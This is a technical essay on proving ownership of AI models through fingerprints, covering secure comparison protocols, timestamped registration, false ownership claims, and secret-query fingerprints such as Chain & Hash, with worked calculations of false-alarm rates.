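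In *Locality-Sensitive Hashing Does Not Guarantee Privacy!*, Turati, Kubicek and colleagues (2023) attacked Google's proposal to use SimHash on people's browsing histories so that advertisers could target groups with similar interests. They searched for made-up histories that matched a given hash, and succeeded every time with 5-bit hashes but only 11% of the time with 25-bit hashes. Their problem was harder than attacking a model fingerprint, because a history either contains a website or doesn't, while the numbers in a fingerprint can take any value. They still reconstructed at least a tenth of the history for at least 30% of users.

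### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is to announce only yes or no, but then the relying party can't distinguish a nearly identical copy with a score of 0.99 from a distantly related model with a score of 0.21, and a judge might care about the difference.

Yes-or-no answers also leak, though more slowly. Rahimi and colleagues start from any vector that the system accepts and move away from it in a random direction until the answer changes. By repeatedly halving the interval, they locate a point on the boundary between acceptance and rejection. Enough boundary points determine the hidden vector. The expected number of attempts is

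1/FMR + P(d + 1),

where P is the number of halvings and FMR is the false match rate, the share of strangers that the system wrongly accepts. With 512 numbers, 20 halvings and a false match rate of 1%, they needed about 10,360 attempts and recovered the hidden vectors almost perfectly. For 4,096 numbers, the second term comes to about 82,000.

The first term would normally protect a model fingerprint. A random vector in 4,096 dimensions reaches a cosine of 0.2 less than once in 10³⁰ tries, so an attacker would not find a starting point by luck. But if the owner has also published a 512-bit hash, the attacker can build a vector with a cosine of 0.27 and start from there.

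A limit on the number of comparisons stops both attacks. Ten exact scores per deposit would reveal very little. Because an attacker can open many accounts, the limit has to cover all customers combined, and the agent has to check who they are. A low limit also hampers an honest owner with many suspects.

Adding random noise to the scores hinders an attacker but makes the comparison less accurate. With a standard deviation of 0.05, an attacker who makes 4,096 submissions ends up with a cosine of about 0.30 instead of 1. The same noise would push a pruned derivative with a true score of 0.295 below the cut-off about 3% of the time. The attacker can also average out the noise by making every submission a hundred times, which brings the cosine back to 0.95, although a limit on comparisons would prevent this.

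For hashes, the owner can keep the planes secret. *Sub-Linear Privacy-Preserving Near-Neighbor Search with Untrusted Server on Large-Scale Datasets* (Riazi, Chen and colleagues, 2016) proposes a way to do this. Two servers each contribute random numbers and compute the hashes jointly, so neither knows the planes. Outsiders then can't hash their own models to compare them with the published list, which was the reason for publishing it. The scheme also fails if the two servers collude.

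An attacker who can obtain hashes of vectors they chose can locate a target vector even if the planes are secret. They estimate the distance from each chosen vector to the target by counting matching bits, then work out the target's position from those distances. To counter this, Riazi and colleagues merge several hash bits into one. If two vectors agree on an ordinary bit with probability p, they agree on a merged bit with probability (pᵏ + 1)/2, where k is the number of bits merged. For distant vectors this probability is close to 1/2, so they all look about equally distant.

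That works for finding close neighbours but not altered copies. With k = 8, unrelated models would agree on 50.2% of bits, the pruned derivative on 50.8%, and a fine-tuned model with a cosine of 0.73 on 55.6%. In a 512-bit hash, chance alone moves the percentage by about two points, so the hash could not distinguish the pruned derivative from an unrelated model.

### Comparing without showing

Secure multi-party computation lets several parties compute a result from their combined secrets without revealing the secrets to one another. The usual technique is secret sharing. To share the number 9 between two people, its owner draws a random number from 0 to 999, say 312, and gives it to the first person, then gives 697 to the second. The shares add up to 1,009, and the last three digits, 009, are the secret. Either share alone is a random number, so neither person can work out the secret from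 their own share.

The developer's toy fingerprint is (0.894, 0.447) and the rival's is (0.8, 0.6). Multiplying by ten and rounding gives a = (9, 4) and b = (8, 6). Their dot product is 72 + 24 = 96, and the cut-off of 0.2 becomes 20. All sums below are modulo 1000, which keeps them between 0 and 999, so −503 becomes 497.

The third party acts as a dealer of random numbers and never receives a or b. It draws two random vectors, u = (512, 87) and w = (340, 655), whose dot product ends in 065. It splits 65 into the shares p = 700 and q = 365. The developer receives u and p, and the rival receives w and q. The comparison then takes two steps.

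1. The developer sends a − u = (497, 917) to the rival, and the rival sends b − w = (668, 351) to the developer. Both messages look random to the recipient.
2. The developer computes u · (b − w) + p = 253. The rival computes (a − u) · b + q = 843.

These two results are shares of the dot product, since 253 + 843 = 1,096, which ends in 096. The method works for any vectors because

(a − u) · b + u · (b − w) + u · w = a · b.

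The companies shouldn't add their shares, because that would reveal the exact score, and they need to learn only whether it is at least 20. To make this possible, the dealer draws another random number, 441, and gives the developer 200 of it and the rival 241. It also prepares a table with a row for each number m from 0 to 999. The entry is 1 if m − 441 lies between 20 and 499, and 0 otherwise (results from 500 to 999 stand for negative scores). The dealer splits every entry into two random shares and gives each company one column of shares.

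The developer announces 253 + 200 = 453, and the rival announces 084, the last three digits of 843 + 241. The total is 537, which is the true score disguised by adding 441. Both companies look up row 537, where the developer finds 618 and the rival finds 383. They reveal these two numbers, which add up to 1,001, or 1 after dropping the leading digit. This means the models match, and neither company has learned the score or the other's vector.

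A real system would use larger numbers, which would make a full table far too long. Function secret sharing compresses the table into two short keys that the parties evaluate separately, as *Flexibility Has a Price* (2026) explains in a study of biometric checks. With Yao's garbled circuits, an older alternative, one party writes the comparison as a circuit of simple logical steps and encrypts it, and the other runs it without being able to read the intermediate values. *Optimizing Privacy-Preserving Primitives to Support LLM-Scale Applications* (Jandali, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) recommends secret sharing for additions and multiplications and garbled circuits for steps such as comparisons.

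The dealer must not collude with either side. If it gave u to the rival, the rival could add u to (497, 917) and recover the developer's fingerprint. The two companies can do without a dealer by generating the random numbers jointly, which takes more computation beforehand.

### Computing on encrypted numbers

Homomorphic encryption allows arithmetic on encrypted numbers. In an additive scheme, anyone can combine the encryptions of x and y into an encryption of x + y without the decryption key. By repeating the addition, they can also multiply an encrypted number by an unencrypted one.

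The developer keeps the decryption key and sends the rival Enc(9) and Enc(4). The rival multiplies the first by 8 and the second by 6, and adds the results:

8 · Enc(9) + 6 · Enc(4) = Enc(96).

If the rival sent this back, the developer would decrypt it and learn the exact score. So the rival first adds a random number, such as 441, and the developer decrypts the sum, 537. The developer now has the disguised score and the rival has the random number, so they can run a comparison protocol as before. *Secure Biometrics* (2013) describes the same two stages for human biometrics.

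Additive schemes can't compute the division and square roots in the formula for cosine similarity. In *Encrypted Vector Similarity Computations Using Partially Homomorphic Encryption*, Serengil (2025) avoids the problem by scaling both vectors to length 1 before encrypting them. Xu and Sheng's fingerprints already have length 1.

Fully homomorphic encryption, which Craig Gentry first achieved in 2009, also lets a server multiply two encrypted numbers. The server can then compare two encrypted vectors and apply the cut-off before anyone decrypts. It is slower, and somebody must still hold the key. If the agent held the key and also received the encrypted fingerprints, it could read them.

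The same protocols would work for Zhang and colleagues' REEF fingerprint, which survives shuffling. Each side can subtract the averages from its own 200-by-200 table and scale the result to length 1. The similarity score is then the dot product of two lists of 40,000 numbers, each about ten times as long as the Llama fingerprint.

### Measured costs

Nobody appears to have published a system that compares two model fingerprints by either method. Xiong and colleagues call their scheme "encrypted fingerprinting", but it uses a secret encoder outside the model to protect a planted fingerprint from people who have the weights. The best evidence on the resources such a comparison needs comes from human biometrics, where the data are similar lists of numbers or bits.

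*CipherFace* (2025) reports times for encrypted comparisons of face vectors with 4,096 numbers, the same length as the Llama fingerprint. Computing one encrypted cosine took 44 or 347 milliseconds, depending on the encryption settings. Encrypting and decrypting take additional time, but a dispute between two companies needs only one comparison.

Searching a registry takes more work. Choi, Woo and Kim (2023) built *Blind-Touch*, which finds a match among 5,000 encrypted human fingerprints in about 0.65 seconds using three computing servers. It reduces each print to 16 numbers. With 64 numbers, the search takes 1.81 seconds. One of the keys is 117 megabytes. *IDFace* (2025) uses a faster arrangement, encrypting the first numbers of all the stored faces together, then all the second numbers, and so on, so that one pass scores many faces.

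Secret sharing is fastest on bits. *Large-Scale MPC* (Bloemen, Gillespie and colleagues, 2024) uses it to compare iris codes, which are strings of bits like SimHashes. The speed was 690,000 comparisons per second on a single processor core. Three parties, each with eight H100 graphics processors, reached 4.29 billion per second, which is fast enough for World ID to check that no person registers twice.

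These figures are for comparing fingerprints that each company has already computed on its own machines in the ordinary way. Running a language model on hidden weights and prompts would take far longer, since the UN handbook gives a slowdown of up to 10,000 times for general multi-party computation.

Human fingerprints also need to be aligned before they are compared, because two prints of the same finger may be rotated or shifted. Model fingerprints usually don't need this step. *Secure Fingerprint Alignment and Matching* (Bayatbabolghani, Blanton and colleagues, 2017) presents protocols that align the prints in secret before comparing them. These protocols reveal an accurate score rather than only a verdict. So does *Blind-Touch*, where the customer's device decrypts the scores and applies the cut-off. Neither design would meet the standard of the ideal broker in a dispute between companies.

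### Participants who cheat

Both of those designs also assume that the participants are honest but curious, meaning that they follow every step correctly but try to learn what they can from the messages. To prove that their server learns nothing, Choi and colleagues replace the encrypted fingerprint with an encrypted list of zeros and show that the server couldn't tell the difference. The proof doesn't cover a server that returns false results.

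A malicious participant may depart from the instructions in any way. In the worked example, the rival should have announced 84. If it announces 4 instead, the total becomes 457, which stands for a score of 16. The two shares in row 457 add up to 0, so the verdict is that the models are unrelated. The developer sees only random-looking numbers, so it has no reason to suspect anything.

A company accused of theft has an obvious motive to cheat, so a dispute requires protocols that resist malicious participants. These protocols make each side prove, without revealing its secrets, that it followed the instructions, but they need more computation and communication. The UN handbook also describes an intermediate type, the covert participant, which cheats only if it expects not to be caught. A company that fears a judge might behave this way.

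Even a protocol secure against malicious participants can't force anyone to finish. According to the handbook, guaranteeing that everyone receives the result requires an honest majority, which two parties don't have if one of them cheats. The rival could see the result first and then disconnect. A court could treat the disconnection as a refusal to cooperate.

### False fingerprints

The rival can cheat without tampering with the protocol by drawing a vector of 4,096 random numbers, scaling it to length 1 and entering it as its fingerprint. Every step then runs correctly, the score is close to zero, and the verdict is that the models are unrelated. The ideal broker would announce the same verdict, because it accepts whatever vector each side hands over.

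The developer can cheat in the same way. If the rival has published a SimHash, the developer can use it to build a vector with a cosine of about 0.27 and obtain a match with a model unrelated to its own.

Secrecy makes such cheating harder to notice. An agent who sees the vectors can ask how a company produced them, or become suspicious when one customer submits thousands of slightly different ones, but an agent who only supplies random numbers can't. A commitment wouldn't help, because a company can commit to an invented vector. Someone still has to establish that the vector came from the model's weights, by computing it themselves, having trusted hardware compute it, or checking a zero-knowledge proof.

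## Registration, timestamps and false claims of ownership

A commitment fixes a file's contents but doesn't show when the owner made the commitment. A registrar can supply the date by recording when each commitment arrived. The registrar can later act as judge and put the registered test questions to the suspect model through its public interface, so the rival who runs it doesn't have to cooperate.

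Most designers of such schemes were concerned with model theft, but a registrar also has to guard against a dishonest developer using the same procedure to claim an honest rival's model.

### The registration procedure

*False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) surveys 16 schemes for proving ownership of a neural network and describes a general procedure that covers them all. The procedure works for both planted and natural fingerprints.

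1. The owner prepares n test inputs and writes down an expected answer for each. The owner's model and its derivatives should give these answers, and other models shouldn't.
2. The owner makes a commitment to its name, its model and the test set, and posts it on a public board that dates every entry.
3. When the owner accuses somebody, it opens the commitment to the judge, who checks that the contents match.
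4. The judge runs the tests on both models and works out how often each gives the expected answer. Both must score above a threshold T.
5. If the accused has registered a model too, the judge checks that the accuser's timestamp is earlier.

The score in step 4 is

A(F) = (1/n) Σ 1[F(xᵢ) = yᵢ],

where F is the model, xᵢ an input and yᵢ its expected answer. The bracket counts 1 if the two agree and 0 otherwise. The judge upholds the claim only if every check succeeds. The accused's weights stay private throughout, but the judge receives the accuser's model, because the commitment covers it.

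Liu and colleagues added the dated commitment themselves because most of the schemes didn't require one. The exception was *DAWN* (Szyller, Marchal and colleagues, 2019), a scheme for models that customers query through an interface and might imitate by training on the answers. DAWN uses a secret key to select fewer than 0.5% of queries and returns wrong answers to them. A model trained on the answers learns these mistakes too. Each customer gets different mistakes, so a match also identifies the account that the copyist used. The owner registers a hash of its model, then a hash of each customer's list of mistakes, and registers longer lists as the customers send more queries.

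Szyller and colleagues also calculated how many matches a judge needs. A model that guesses at random among m labels gives the expected one with probability 1/m. If the judge tolerates a share e of wrong answers in n tests, a guessing model passes with probability

P = Σ_{i=0}^{⌊en⌋} C(n, i) · ((m − 1)/m)ⁱ · (1/m)ⁿ⁻ⁱ,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i tests out of n. With 256 labels and 70 tests, the judge can tolerate 80% wrong answers and P is still below 2⁻⁶⁴. Fourteen matches are enough, provided that an innocent model really does no better than guess.

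Under DAWN's rules, an accused company can contest the verdict by giving its original model to the judge in confidence. The judge confirms that the submitted model gives the same answers to the test inputs as the one behind the interface, then hashes the submitted model and looks up the hash on the public board. If the accused registered first, its model counts as the original. A company that never registered can't use this defence.

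Under these rules, the first party to register a model wins, even if someone else trained it. In the running case, the developer gave an early copy to a business partner. If the developer had not yet registered the model, and the rival registered the leaked copy first, the rival would win. The developer therefore has to register the model before sharing it outside the company. An honest company also has to register every version it puts into service, because one round of fine-tuning changes the hash.

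### Frauds that a timestamp stops

A rival that did copy the model could accuse the developer of copying instead. It could extract the developer's secret tests from the copy and present them as its own, plant a second fingerprint, or search the finished model for inputs that happen to produce odd answers and call those its fingerprint. Liu and colleagues point out that all three forgeries require access to the model. If the developer registered before releasing it, the rival's claim has a later date and fails.

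Registration dates matter because a second fingerprint doesn't erase the first. *EmbTracker* (2026), which presents a scheme for language models that several parties train together, reports that both fingerprints remain readable after an attacker adds a second one. It proposes that owners register their secret triggers with a trusted authority, which would settle disputes in favour of the claimant with the earliest timestamp.

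Other designs try to settle ownership without relying on dates. *Invariant-based Robust Weights Watermark for Large Language Models* (2025) tests which party can produce the original, unwatermarked model. A forger has only the watermarked copy, so every version it can offer still contains the owner's watermark. In *CHIP*, Xu, Cui and Chang (2025) derive the owner's embedded signature from a hash of a secret input, so a forger can't work backward from the signature to a second input that matches it. They tested this on image and graph classifiers.

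Xiong and colleagues object that outsiders can use natural fingerprints to pose as a model's owner. An early timestamp also answers this objection, but it protects only people who have registered, and in 2023 Liu and colleagues knew of no model with a timestamp. A dishonest accuser can query a victim's unregistered model first and design the tests around its answers.

### Tests that unrelated models also pass

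A dishonest accuser can also get past the timestamp check by registering, well in advance, tests that many independent models will pass, then waiting for a competitor to release a valuable model. The judge will find that the date is genuine, the commitment opens correctly, and the competitor's model gives the expected answers.

Many schemes require test inputs that the owner's model gets wrong, such as a picture of a cat that it labels "truck", because the correct answer, "cat", would be too obvious to identify the model. But independent models often make the same mistakes. An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to make a model misclassify it, and an example that works on one model often works on others trained for the same task on similar data.

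Liu and colleagues made such images by training a model of their own, F_A, and several independent helper models. They then altered each image x̂, whose true label is y, to maximise

L(F_A(x̂), y) + Σ_F β_F L(F(x̂), y).

The loss L is large when a model gets the label wrong, the sum runs over the helper models, and the weights β_F balance them. A cap on the change to each pixel kept the pictures recognisable. An image that fools ten models is likely to fool another model trained later.

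### Setting the threshold

Whether the trick works depends on the threshold T, which the judge has to set before any claim arrives and apply to everyone. To choose T, the judge trains a model, prepares a proper test set and measures how other models score on it, as an honest owner would. Liu and colleagues describe three ways to turn those scores into a threshold. The figures below are for a scheme with planted fingerprints, on a dataset of small images in ten categories.

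| Threshold | How the judge sets it | Value | Whom it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | Highest score of any independently trained model | 10.0% | Accusers, including dishonest ones |
| Mixed | Average over independent models and known copies | 29.0% | Neither side strongly |
| Extracted | Lowest score of any known copy | 48.0% | The accused, including thieves |

Liu and colleagues consider the mixed threshold the most sensible in practice. A model guessing among ten labels would score above 29% on 100 images only about once in 40 million tries. But an innocent model with a different design and different training data scored 94.3% on their dishonest test set, because it had the same weaknesses as the models the accuser had practised on.

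They tested six of the 16 schemes, and the false claims succeeded against all of them at the mixed threshold. One target was Rekognition, Amazon's commercial image-analysis service, although they knew nothing about its design or training data. The false claim against it scored 68.4%, above the threshold of 42.4%. An accuser whose own model had 75.0% accuracy could still claim one with 86.3%. Preparing the images took less than 20 minutes on one graphics processor, plus the time to train the helpers.

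The extracted threshold protected innocent parties somewhat better. Liu and colleagues write that false claims exceeded it in every scheme but one, but their figures include another exception. In the hardest test on the small images, DAWN's threshold was 76.0% and the false claim reached only 69.3%.

The study assumed that the accuser could obtain data similar to the accused's training data, which might be impossible for a valuable model if that data is rare or private.

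### Remedies and their costs

The judge can train some control models and run the accuser's tests on them. If the tests identify these models as copies, even though the judge knows they are not, the tests are worthless and the judge rejects the claim. Liu and colleagues consider this more effective than asking the accuser for a proof. However, the judge has to pay for the training, and an accuser who can learn how the controls behave may design tests that don't flag them but still flag other models. The judge therefore has to limit the number of disputes or charge for them. The controls are also of little use if the victim never registered, because the accuser can then build tests that flag only the victim's model.

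The judge could instead write the tests. For a natural fingerprint, the judge can wait until a dispute arises to write them, so the owner needs to register only its name and model beforehand. But somebody has to give the judge the owner's model. For a planted fingerprint, the judge has to choose the triggers before the owner releases the model. Every owner would then have to deal with the judge for every model, even though most of those models would never be in a dispute. This remedy doesn't work for DAWN, because its test inputs are whatever customers happened to send.

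A third possibility is for the accuser to prove cryptographically that it made the tests according to the rules. This doesn't help with planted fingerprints, because the accuser can choose adversarial images first and then follow every later step correctly. For natural fingerprints, the proof would also have to cover the training of the accuser's model, because the accuser could rig that too. Liu and colleagues judge that such a proof would take an overwhelming amount of computation. Russinovich and Salem's Chain & Hash uses a restriction for language models that takes less computation: a hash determines the expected answers, so the owner can't choose them.

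Honest companies could also train their models to resist adversarial examples. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, this cut the false claim's score from 94.3% to 32.5%, still above the 29.0% threshold for the scheme in the table. It also seems a lot to ask of companies that have done nothing wrong, since it lowered the model's accuracy from 86.3% to 83.1% and such training takes 3 to 30 times as long as usual.

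### A target fixed in advance

Some schemes measure whether two models react similarly to the test inputs, rather than whether they make the same mistakes. Shao and colleagues showed that a dishonest accuser can exploit these schemes by using unusually easy images. Every competent model recognises such images with high confidence, so even unrelated models react alike. In one scheme, tested on dog breeds, the average distance between unrelated models fell from 0.131 to 0.093, while real copies averaged 0.108. The attack pushed unrelated models closer than the average copy in three of six tests.

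FIT-Print, their remedy, requires the owner to choose a pattern in advance, such as a small logo on a 16-by-16 grid where each square is a bit, either 1 or −1. The owner then alters a set of images until the bits computed from the model's responses match the logo, and registers the model, images and logo together. In the FIT-ModelDiff variant, a bit is 1 if the model's outputs for an original image and its altered version have a cosine similarity of at least 0.92, and −1 otherwise. The FIT-LIME variant computes the bits from how much each region of an image affects the model's certainty.

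The judge extracts the bits from the suspect model and counts the errors. To set the largest acceptable share of errors τ for a pattern of k bits, Shao and colleagues require

Σ_{d=0}^{⌊τk⌋} C(k, d) / 2ᵏ ≤ κ,

where κ is the chance of a false alarm that the judge will accept. The left side is the probability that k coin tosses reproduce the pattern with at most ⌊τk⌋ errors. For 256 bits and κ = 10⁻⁹, the judge can accept 80 errors, and τ is 0.316.

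FIT-Print recognised all 48 copies in the main experiment, which included fine-tuned, pruned and imitated models. It raised no false alarms in 144 comparisons with independent models, whereas two older schemes raised them in 30.6% and 39.6% of cases. Shao and colleagues also simulated a false claim of ownership by tuning the images on independent models as well as their own. The error rates of independent models hardly changed and stayed above the threshold. Publishing the logo did little harm, since a copyist who knew it and trained the model against it raised the error rate only to 14.9%.

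The formula is less reassuring than the results because it treats an innocent model's bits as coin tosses, while false claims are a danger because innocent models behave predictably. When the interface returned only a label without probabilities, independent models had average error rates of 36.9% and 39.9% in the two variants, compared with the 50% expected from coin tosses. There were still no false alarms in the experiment, but the margin above 31.6% was small. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that they have no formal proof of resistance to false claims.

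FIT-ModelDiff also seems open to a cruder attack. For each 1 in the logo, the accuser can register an unaltered image, which any model treats the same as the original. For each −1, the accuser can change the image so much that any competent model treats it differently. Unrelated models would then reproduce most of the logo. Shao and colleagues' own attack may have missed this because their method penalises large alterations. A judge could refuse heavily altered images, but the accuser could then try the subtler adversarial examples that Liu and colleagues used. FIT-LIME isn't open to this attack because it doesn't compare pairs of images.

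### False claims against language models

In their survey of language-model copyright, Xu and colleagues present FIT-Print as a way to reduce false claims. The evidence for it comes mostly from image classifiers. Shao and colleagues tested it on only two text models, BERT and GPT-2, which are small and date from 2018 and 2019. Error rates ranged from 0 to 18.8%, below the threshold of 22.7%, but the text results include no independent models or false claims. The reported rates are all multiples of 1/32, which suggests a 32-bit pattern. If so, the coin-toss formula gives a false-alarm chance of about one in 950 instead of one in a billion.

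A dishonest accuser can easily find questions that other people's models will also answer as registered. *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification* (2026) notes that unrelated models may share public knowledge and answer natural questions identically. Unlikely answers aren't reliable evidence either, because chat models follow instructions. If the registered question ends with "reply only with the words violet anchor", nearly every chat model will pass. A judge who reads that question will reject it. But a dishonest question written as a string of meaningless characters wouldn't stand out, because some honest tests also use unreadable strings chosen by an optimiser.

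*SELF* (Zhang, Xu and Zheng, 2025) reports the most direct test on language models. It used REEF, the fingerprint that compares how two models group a set of prompts, to measure the similarity between Llama 2 and seven unrelated models. The measured similarity depended heavily on where the 200 prompts came from.

| Source of the prompts | REEF score for seven unrelated models |
|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions) | 0.19 to 0.24 |
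| ConfAIde (privacy) | 0.23 to 0.27 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF (safety) | 0.43 to 0.52 |
| ToxiGen (hateful and harmless statements) | 0.47 to 0.64 |
| SST2 (film reviews) | 0.59 to 0.68 |

A timestamp wouldn't stop an accuser from exploiting this. The accuser could register the film reviews today and use them against a model that doesn't exist yet, since they raised the score of all seven models and would probably do the same for a new one. One likely reason is that any competent model separates favourable reviews from hostile ones. Zhang, Xu and Zheng overstate the effect when they conclude that it practically wipes out the margin between related and unrelated models. The derivatives of Llama 2 in their comparison score above 0.92 on REEF, and all seven unrelated models would have fallen below a cut-off of 0.8. But a judge who had set the cut-off at 0.5 using TruthfulQA would have wrongly found all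 seven to be related when tested on the film reviews. The judge therefore has to fix the prompts as well as the cut-off, or recalibrate the cut-off for whatever prompts the owner deposited.

They also attacked HuRef, a fingerprint computed from a model's weights and a chosen input. Starting with random strings of tokens, they kept those that made Llama 2 and the unrelated Qwen1.5-7B look most alike, mixed and mutated them, and repeated this for 100 generations. The similarity rose from 28% to 95%. This search needs both models, so an accuser couldn't have run it before Qwen existed. Early registration would have protected Qwen's makers, but it doesn't protect the many models that nobody has registered.

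Neither experiment fully repeats Liu and colleagues' study, in which the accuser optimises its tests in advance and then tries them on models it has never seen. No one seems to have run such a study on modern language models, so the success rate on them is unknown.

For language models, controls are easier to get than they were in 2023, because the judge can download hundreds of models instead of training its own. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) calibrates its thresholds on downloaded models that don't derive from the owner's, and covers five base models and about 700 suspects. The judge has to repeat the calibration with each accuser's questions, because a threshold that suits honest questions doesn't protect against rigged ones. It also has to check that the controls aren't related to the accuser's model, since the accuser's tests ought to flag related models.

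Zhang, Xu and Zheng's own solution uses no test inputs, so an accuser has no questions to rig. Each layer of a language model contains two tables of weights, W_Q and W_K, that determine which earlier words the model attends to. Part of their fingerprint comes from the singular values of the product W_Q W_Kᵀ, which measure how strongly the product stretches space in different directions. Shuffling the model's dimensions doesn't change these values. On a benchmark of 65 models, the method classified 99.6% of cases correctly, against 89.4% for REEF, although they chose the cut-off partly because it did best on that benchmark. The judge also needs the weights of both models, so the rival has to cooperate.

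## Testing a suspect model with secret queries

A developer can fingerprint its model before release by fine-tuning it to give unusual answers to secret questions. If the rival's service later gives the same answers, it is probably running a derivative of the developer's model. The developer can run this test even if the rival refuses to hand over its weights, because anyone who opens an account can buy answers from the service.

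Such a test examines the model that actually answers customers, but the developer has to show the rival every question it asks.

### What each question gives away

The provider can store any question sent to its servers. If the question looks ordinary, the provider learns little until the developer reveals the question and its answer in court. Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, advise developers to make the worst-case assumption that a question becomes public and useless after one test.

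A third party can make the questions last longer. A workable procedure would have four steps.

1. Before releasing the model, the developer deposits the questions and answers with the third party and publishes a commitment to them.
2. When a dispute arises, the third party opens several ordinary accounts with the suspect service and asks some of the questions, scattered among everyday ones.
3. It publishes the number of questions, the number of matches and the threshold, which it announced beforehand.
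4. It keeps the transcript secret but publishes a commitment to it, so that a court can check the transcript later.

The rival still receives the test questions, but it isn't told which of its customers' prompts they are, so it could try to recognise them by their appearance. *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* (Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues, 2025) measured how well a language model could do this. The model recognised an older method's test questions, which were random strings, but none of those written in natural language.

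Publishing only a score is unfair to an innocent defendant, who can't examine the evidence. A court would probably let the defendant's expert read the transcript in confidence. The third party should then retire those questions, because it can't be sure the expert will keep them secret.

### How many matches are enough

An innocent model may give a planted answer by luck. Suppose the third party asks 20 questions, and an independently trained model has a 1% chance of matching on each. The probability of three or more matches is

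P(X ≥ 3) = 1 − Σ_{i=0}^{2} C(20, i) · 0.01ⁱ · 0.99²⁰⁻ⁱ = 1 − 0.8179 − 0.1652 − 0.0159 ≈ 0.0010.

Three matches therefore occur by chance about once in 1,000 checks. Two would occur once in 59 checks, and four once in about 23,000.

A higher threshold also lets more copies escape detection. If fine-tuning has left a copy with a 20% chance of giving each planted answer, the copy produces at least three matches 79% of the time but at least four only 59% of the time.

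The one-in-1,000 figure depends on the 1% being right, the questions being independent and the third party running the test only once. Small departures from these conditions change the figure greatly.

| Change to the test | Chance of a false alarm |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,000 |
| The chance of a lucky match is 5% instead of 1% | 1 in 13 |
| The 20 questions are ten pairs of near-duplicates | 1 in 230 |
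| One innocent model in ten matches 10% of the time, and the others never do | 1 in 31 |
| The tester asks each question ten times and counts any match | 3 in 10 |
| The tester checks 100 innocent services | 1 in 10 that at least one fails |

The fourth row is the easiest to overlook, because the average chance of a match is still 1%. Models do differ in this way because, as *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* notes, some share training data or have similar designs. The third party therefore has to look at the worst results as well as the average when it calibrates its threshold on innocent models.

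Language models choose their words partly at random, so a copy may give the planted answer only on the third attempt. Repeating a query helps catch such a copy, but it also gives a model that isn't a copy more chances to match. The third party therefore has to fix the number of attempts in advance and include them in the calculation. It also has to count checks that found nothing, including any that the developer ran privately before choosing whom to accuse.

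### Chain & Hash

Chain & Hash, a method from Microsoft, uses a hash to assign the answers, which is meant to prevent false claims. In *Hey, That's My Model!*, the owner writes a set Q of ten questions and draws up a list R of 256 possible answers, such as "Sure" and "Without a doubt". For each question qᵢ, it computes

Hᵢ = SHA-256(qᵢ ‖ Q ‖ R)

and takes the remainder when Hᵢ is divided by 256. This number gives the position of the answer on the list. The hash covers the whole set, so changing one word in one question reassigns all ten answers.

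The owner then trains the model to begin its replies with the assigned answers. Russinovich and colleagues count two matches out of ten as proof of ownership. They assume that an unrelated model matches once in 1,000 questions, which gives a false-alarm rate of 4.48 × 10⁻⁵, or about one in 22,000.

A more cautious calculation drops that assumption. If no listed answer is the beginning of another, an innocent model's reply can begin with at most one of them. The hash assigns that answer with probability 1/256, so two or more matches out of ten occur about once in 1,500 checks. This holds even if the model strongly favors certain answers, because the assignment is random.

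Russinovich and colleagues planted fingerprints in four models with up to 13 billion weights. The models gave the expected answers with a probability of 93.8% to 100%. To measure how well the fingerprints survived, they counted the rounds of questioning needed for a 99% chance of two different matches. After fine-tuning on medical conversations, the chat version of the 8-billion-weight Llama 3 needed between 1 and 25 rounds, depending on the provider's instructions. The base version usually needed fewer than 40 after fine-tuning, but one case took 270.

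The published false-alarm rate applies only to a single round, and running many rounds makes the evidence much weaker. If an innocent model has a one-in-1,000 chance of matching in each round, it will produce two different matches within 25 rounds about 2.4% of the time and within 270 rounds 72% of the time.

Russinovich and colleagues also write that Chain & Hash can remove reliance on a trusted third party when combined with other fingerprints. The hash lets anyone check that the answers follow from the questions, but people still have to trust someone on several other points.

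| What people still have to trust | Why the hash doesn't settle it |
|---|---|
| The date | A hash is the same whenever somebody computes it. Under the paper's rules, a dispute goes to whoever can show a fingerprint on the earliest public version of the model, so somebody needs a reliable record of versions. |
| The choice of questions and answers | The claimant supplies both lists and may have tried many before settling on these. |
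| The transcript | Anyone can type up a false conversation. Others can repeat the test only while the service still gives the same answers. |
| The chance of a lucky match | Somebody has to measure it on innocent models. |
| The next test | To prove its claim, the owner has to show the questions, and the provider can then block them. |

Letting the accuser choose the questions leaves a serious gap. Russinovich and colleagues argue that forgery is infeasible because the chance of guessing all ten answers is (1/256)¹⁰, but an accuser needs only two matches. Without training any model, a dishonest accuser could find ten questions that the rival's model already answers with openings from the list, such as "Sure". Rewording one question reassigns the answers, so the accuser can keep rewording it until two of the other nine assigned answers match what the model already says. This is likely to happen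 within about 2,000 attempts, which take a computer a fraction of a second.

Requiring eight matches would make this search infeasible, but the test would then miss many real copies. A better remedy is to add a random number to the hash after the owner has committed to its questions and before it trains the model. A third party could supply the number, or everyone could agree to use a public lottery draw. Either way, someone would still have to vouch that the commitment came before the number and the training came after it.

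### Thousands of questions

Nasery and colleagues accept that testing uses up questions, so they plant a very large number. Because each unnatural answer slightly damages the model, they choose answers that are unusual but still sensible. For example, the model might learn to answer "What is the official language of Germany?" with "Deutsch" instead of "German".

To find such an answer, the owner ranks the possible next words by the probability that the unmodified model gives them. The owner skips the most likely words, which together account for 80% of the probability, and picks one of the next three at random. Nasery and colleagues planted 24,576 pairs this way in the 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1 without much loss of quality. After they fine-tuned such models on Alpaca, a collection of general instructions, 77% of the pairs survived when they had planted 1,024, and over 60% when they had planted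 8,192.

Because the owner picks among k words at random, an innocent model matches with a probability of at most 1/k, whatever it tends to say. For M questions and a threshold of m matches, where m is above M/k, Nasery and colleagues bound the false-alarm rate by

exp(−(2/M)(m − M/k)²).

With k = 3, the third party could ask 100 questions at a time and require 49 matches, which an innocent model would reach less than once in 1,000 checks. A copy that had kept 60% of its pairs would reach the threshold about 99% of the time. A stock of 8,192 pairs would be enough for 81 checks.

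The large stock also helps an owner that shares early copies with several partners. If each copy contains a different selection of pairs, the answers can show which copy leaked. Nasery and colleagues simulated 2,048 recipients, up to three of whom combined their copies to avoid detection. About 500 pairs per copy were enough to identify at least one of the colluding recipients almost every time.

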